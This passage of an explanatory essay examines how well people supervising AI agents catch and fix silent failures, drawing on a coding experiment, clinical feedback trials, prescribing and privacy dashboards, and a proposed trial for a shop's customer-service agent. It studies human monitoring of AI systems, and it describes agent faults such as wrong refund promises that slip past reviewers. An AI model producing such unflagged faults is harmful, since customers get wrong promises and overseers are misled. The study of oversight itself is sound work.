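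Knowledge of the work probably helps too. Self-rated beginners fixed 17% of the silent failures, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These results fit Bainbridge's argument that supervising automation requires skill in the work itself.

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent failures they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repairs, so making everyone take longer wouldn't necessarily help.

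In four cases, participants recognised the fault but failed to fix it. Other studies also distinguish between noticing errors and correcting them. In *EduPanel* (2026), which tested an AI system that rates teaching videos, experts caught 44% of the errors that researchers had planted in its ratings. They revised their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right, though some may have had nothing to revise because their own rating was already correct. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite a comparison of ways to supervise agents that operate computers, in which the method affected how many problematic actions users were exposed to more than their ability to correct them.

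### After a visible failure

An obvious mistake might make people check the agent's next piece of work more carefully. In the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent failures (50%) that came straight after a visible one. When one correct task came between the two, they fixed 1 of 11 (9%).

The 11 tasks came from only six people, too few to conclude that a single success is enough to make people complacent again, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. The 9% is also strangely low. Participants who met the silent failure before the visible one in a round fixed it 39% of the time. If a visible failure makes people more careful for a while, their performance should then return to about 39%, not drop far below it. Chance, or something about those six people, probably explains part of the drop. Overall, a visible failure earlier in the round made almost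 no difference.

More encouragingly, after participants saw how their three first-round solutions had done, the share of silent failures they fixed rose from 28% (10 of 36) to 51% (18 of 35). They were no more likely than before to make extra checks, but more of their checks led them to recognise the fault. Their average confidence hardly changed.

Seeing the results may have caused this improvement, but every participant saw them, so there is no comparison group. By the second round, participants had also practised with the interface and learned that the study contained hidden faults; one suspected "a trap in the questions".

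The rise is harder to interpret because the tasks varied in difficulty. Participants fixed 75% of the silent failures in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest. The researchers randomised which set of tasks came first, and the improvement remained after they adjusted for the task, so easier tasks in the second round probably don't explain all of it. But the adjustment is imprecise, because only 11 or 12 people faced each silent failure, and it can't remove the effect of practice.

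The agent's code was also wrong in two tasks out of three, much more often than in ordinary work. People miss more faults when faults are rare (the low-prevalence effect), so the shop's manager would probably do worse than these participants.

### Two kinds of feedback

Participants learned from their results both that the agent's code had been wrong and that they had missed the error. At the shop, feedback on the system's faults could be "the agent promised this customer 30 days, and the limit is 14". Feedback on the checker's own performance could be "you approved six of the ten conversations that contained a wrong promise".

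To repair the agent and learn what its faults look like, the manager needs the message about the 30-day promise. The count of missed promises shows how many similar ones they have approved, which the message doesn't reveal and people can't easily work out for themselves. *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science?*, a review of performance feedback in healthcare, says one reason to provide feedback is that professionals have limited ability to assess themselves.

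Both kinds of feedback require ground truth, a reliable record of the right answer. In the coding experiment, this record existed because the researchers had planted the faults. The shop may learn that a promise was wrong only when a customer tries to return a sofa three weeks later. By then the manager has forgotten why the conversation looked fine, and may have approved a hundred others for the same reason.

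Many faults are never discovered, which distorts the feedback. Suppose the manager reads ten conversations with wrong promises and catches four, and one of the other six customers complains. The manager now knows of five faults and caught four of them, so the catch rate appears to be 80% when it is really 40%. The agent also looks better than it is, because only five of its ten faults are known. More complaints would make both the catch rate and the fault count more accurate.

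People can learn to judge an AI system with enough practice. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants got better over repeated trials at judging how far to rely on an AI's stated confidence, even when that confidence was systematically distorted or inverted. But an experiment can fit many trials into one session, while the shop's manager may see only a few confirmed faults in a year.

Medicine has far more evidence on the effects of giving professionals feedback on their performance. *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods* describes a Cochrane review of 140 randomised trials. The feedback raised compliance with recommended practice by a median of 4.3 percentage points. A quarter of the programmes had no effect or made things worse, and another quarter had fairly large benefits.

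The gains were larger when performance was poor to begin with, when a supervisor or colleague gave the feedback, when they gave it more than once, and when it included explicit targets and an action plan. For the shop, a regular conversation about missed faults may therefore work better than a score in the corner of the dashboard. The shop probably won't see gains of the same size, because following a guideline is a different skill from spotting a wrong promise.

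### A prescribing dashboard few doctors opened

A dashboard gives feedback only to people who open it. Linder and colleagues (2010), in *Electronic Health Record Feedback to Improve Antibiotic Prescribing for Acute Respiratory Infections*, randomly assigned 27 primary care practices in Massachusetts to get a new dashboard or carry on as usual. The dashboard showed clinicians how often they prescribed antibiotics for illnesses such as bronchitis and sore throats, alongside their colleagues' figures and national benchmarks. Monthly emails reminded them about it.

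Over nine months, 72 of the 258 clinicians with access (28%) opened the dashboard, 47 of them only once. Those who opened it prescribed antibiotics at 42% of visits for these illnesses, compared with 50% for those who never did.

This doesn't show that the dashboard reduced prescribing, because the clinicians chose whether to open it. A doctor who already worries about overusing antibiotics is more likely to look. The clinicians who opened it were also older, more often staff physicians, and saw more patients. The researchers had no data on how the two groups prescribed before the trial, so they couldn't check whether the gap already existed. Even that check wouldn't have been conclusive, since a doctor might open the dashboard because they had just decided to prescribe less.

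To avoid the problem, the researchers compared everyone in the practices that got the dashboard, whether or not they opened it, with everyone in the other practices. Both groups prescribed antibiotics at 47% of visits.

That comparison measures the effect of offering a dashboard, which is what a manager deciding whether to introduce one needs to know. It is less informative about the effect of using one. If opening the dashboard had cut prescribing by eight points, and 28% of clinicians opened it, the overall rate would have fallen by only about two points, and the trial was designed to detect a fall of seven. Converted to percentages, its confidence interval for the dashboard group runs from a prescribing rate of about 38% to one of about 55%. The dashboard may therefore have helped the few clinicians who used it, but the trial was too small to tell.

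Linder and colleagues suggest several reasons why the dashboard might not have helped. It showed past prescribing, so a doctor had to remember it when the next coughing patient arrived. Clinicians were paid mostly for how much work they did, and none of their bonuses depended on antibiotics. At the furniture shop, a monthly chart of wrong promises would likewise come too late to stop them, and a manager judged on response times would have little reason to study it.

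The wider evidence on such dashboards is limited. *Effectiveness of interactive dashboards as audit and feedback tools in primary care* (Meier, Jäger and colleagues, 2025) found only six controlled studies. Four combined the dashboard with other measures, such as staff training or financial incentives. All four reported some benefit, but nobody can tell how much came from the dashboard.

The other two studies, the antibiotic trial and a Danish diabetes trial, tested a dashboard alone and got opposite results. In the Danish trial, doctors got feedback on their care of people with type 2 diabetes, and they changed their prescribing. The rate at which patients collected prescriptions for diabetes tablets was about 21 percentage points higher than in the control group, but average blood sugar and cholesterol levels were not measurably better.

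A dashboard may help more with diabetes than with a sore throat, because the same patient comes back and the doctor has time to act. An outdated policy document is more like diabetes than a single wrong refund is, because the fault lasts and the manager can still correct it after seeing last week's figures.

Meier and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as low, and only the antibiotic trial reported in detail how much clinicians used the dashboard. The review cites lower prescribing among that dashboard's users as a sign of what dashboards could achieve, but these are the same self-selected users. An earlier review by Bucalon and colleagues looks more positive, with improved clinical indicators in seven of nine studies and high usability scores. However, it didn't assess study quality, and it found that the dashboards had few features to help clinicians interpret their own figures.

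### When looking mainly reassures

Looking at a dashboard can also change how people feel about a system without leading them to change anything. *Are Privacy Dashboards Good for End Users?* (Farke, Balash and colleagues, 2021) studied Google's My Activity, a page where people can see and delete the searches, videos and locations Google has recorded about them. In the study, 153 people explored their own page for two minutes and then answered questions about some of the entries. Only 36% had visited the page before.

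A third of the participants were surprised by what they saw, and 35% said it was more than they had expected. But 40% became less concerned about Google's data collection, while only 15% became more concerned. Afterwards, 37% said they would change a setting, and about a quarter said they would use Google's products differently. The study didn't check whether they did. One participant who didn't plan to return said they had better things to do with their time.

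The fall in concern is weaker evidence than it looks because the study had no control group, and the people who were most worried at the start had the most room to become less worried. Some of the reassurance may also have been justified, since participants had just learned they could delete their data.

In the study, the people who became more worried had about 12 times the odds of planning to use Google differently. The study didn't test whether people catch faults, because My Activity doesn't label any entry as a mistake. But if AI dashboards work similarly, a tidy page of ordinary records will mostly calm the people who look at it, and few will act unless something alarms them. Calming people is fine when the system works well, but during the month of wrong promises it would have made the shop's manager less likely to investigate.

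### A trial on a live agent

A company that sells one AI customer-service agent to many shops could test displays and feedback separately. Every shop would have a working dashboard, a person assigned to read it and half an hour a week for checking, so a difference in results couldn't come from some people never opening the dashboard. The company would randomly assign the shops to four groups.

| Display | Results withheld until the end | Results every week |
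|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traces | Group A | Group B |
| Traces with each promise shown beside the shop's current policy | Group C | Group D |

The company could test whether people correct failures as well as catch them by giving each shop a practice copy of the agent that never talks to real customers. It would plant faults in the copy, such as an outdated document or a wrong refund limit, and mix the resulting conversations with many sound ones so that failures stay uncommon. It would then record whether the reader flags a bad conversation, finds the cause and fixes it, and how long each step takes. It would also record how many sound conversations the reader wrongly flags and how confident the reader is.

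All groups would get the same planted faults in random order, because some faults are far harder to spot than others. A few should be faults that the policy comparison can't reveal, such as a mistake in the policy text. If groups C and D miss more of these than A and B, the new display is giving false reassurance.

Groups A and B would get the same amount of practice, as would C and D, so any extra improvement in B and D would come from the weekly results. The *Looks Fine to Me* experiment couldn't separate the effect of feedback from that of practice. The company could also stop the weekly results after six months and see whether the readers stay better at catching faults.

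Readers might learn to spot only planted faults. To check this, experts would thoroughly read a random sample of each shop's real conversations and record how long real faults lasted before anyone corrected them. Real faults are rarer than planted ones, so this comparison would be less precise.

The trial would need more people than the 12 in each study of Magentic-UI. If readers normally catch 40% of planted faults and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 55%, the formula used for the setup trial gives about 170 faults for each side of the comparison. That treats every fault as an independent test, but a reader who catches one fault is more likely to catch the next. With ten faults per reader and a correlation of 0.2 between the same reader's results, the number is multiplied by $1 + 9 \times 0.2 = 2.8$, giving 476 faults, or about 48 readers, per side. Since every shop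 counts in both the display comparison and the feedback comparison, 96 shops would be enough for both. Testing whether feedback works better with one display than the other would take more shops.

If groups C and D correct more faults than A and B, the old display was a barrier. If they are only faster and more confident, the new display saves time but doesn't make customers safer. If B and D improve, that would mean readers had lacked feedback on their own performance. If readers in every group flag the faults but don't repair them, the company should look at what they are allowed to change and whether they know how.
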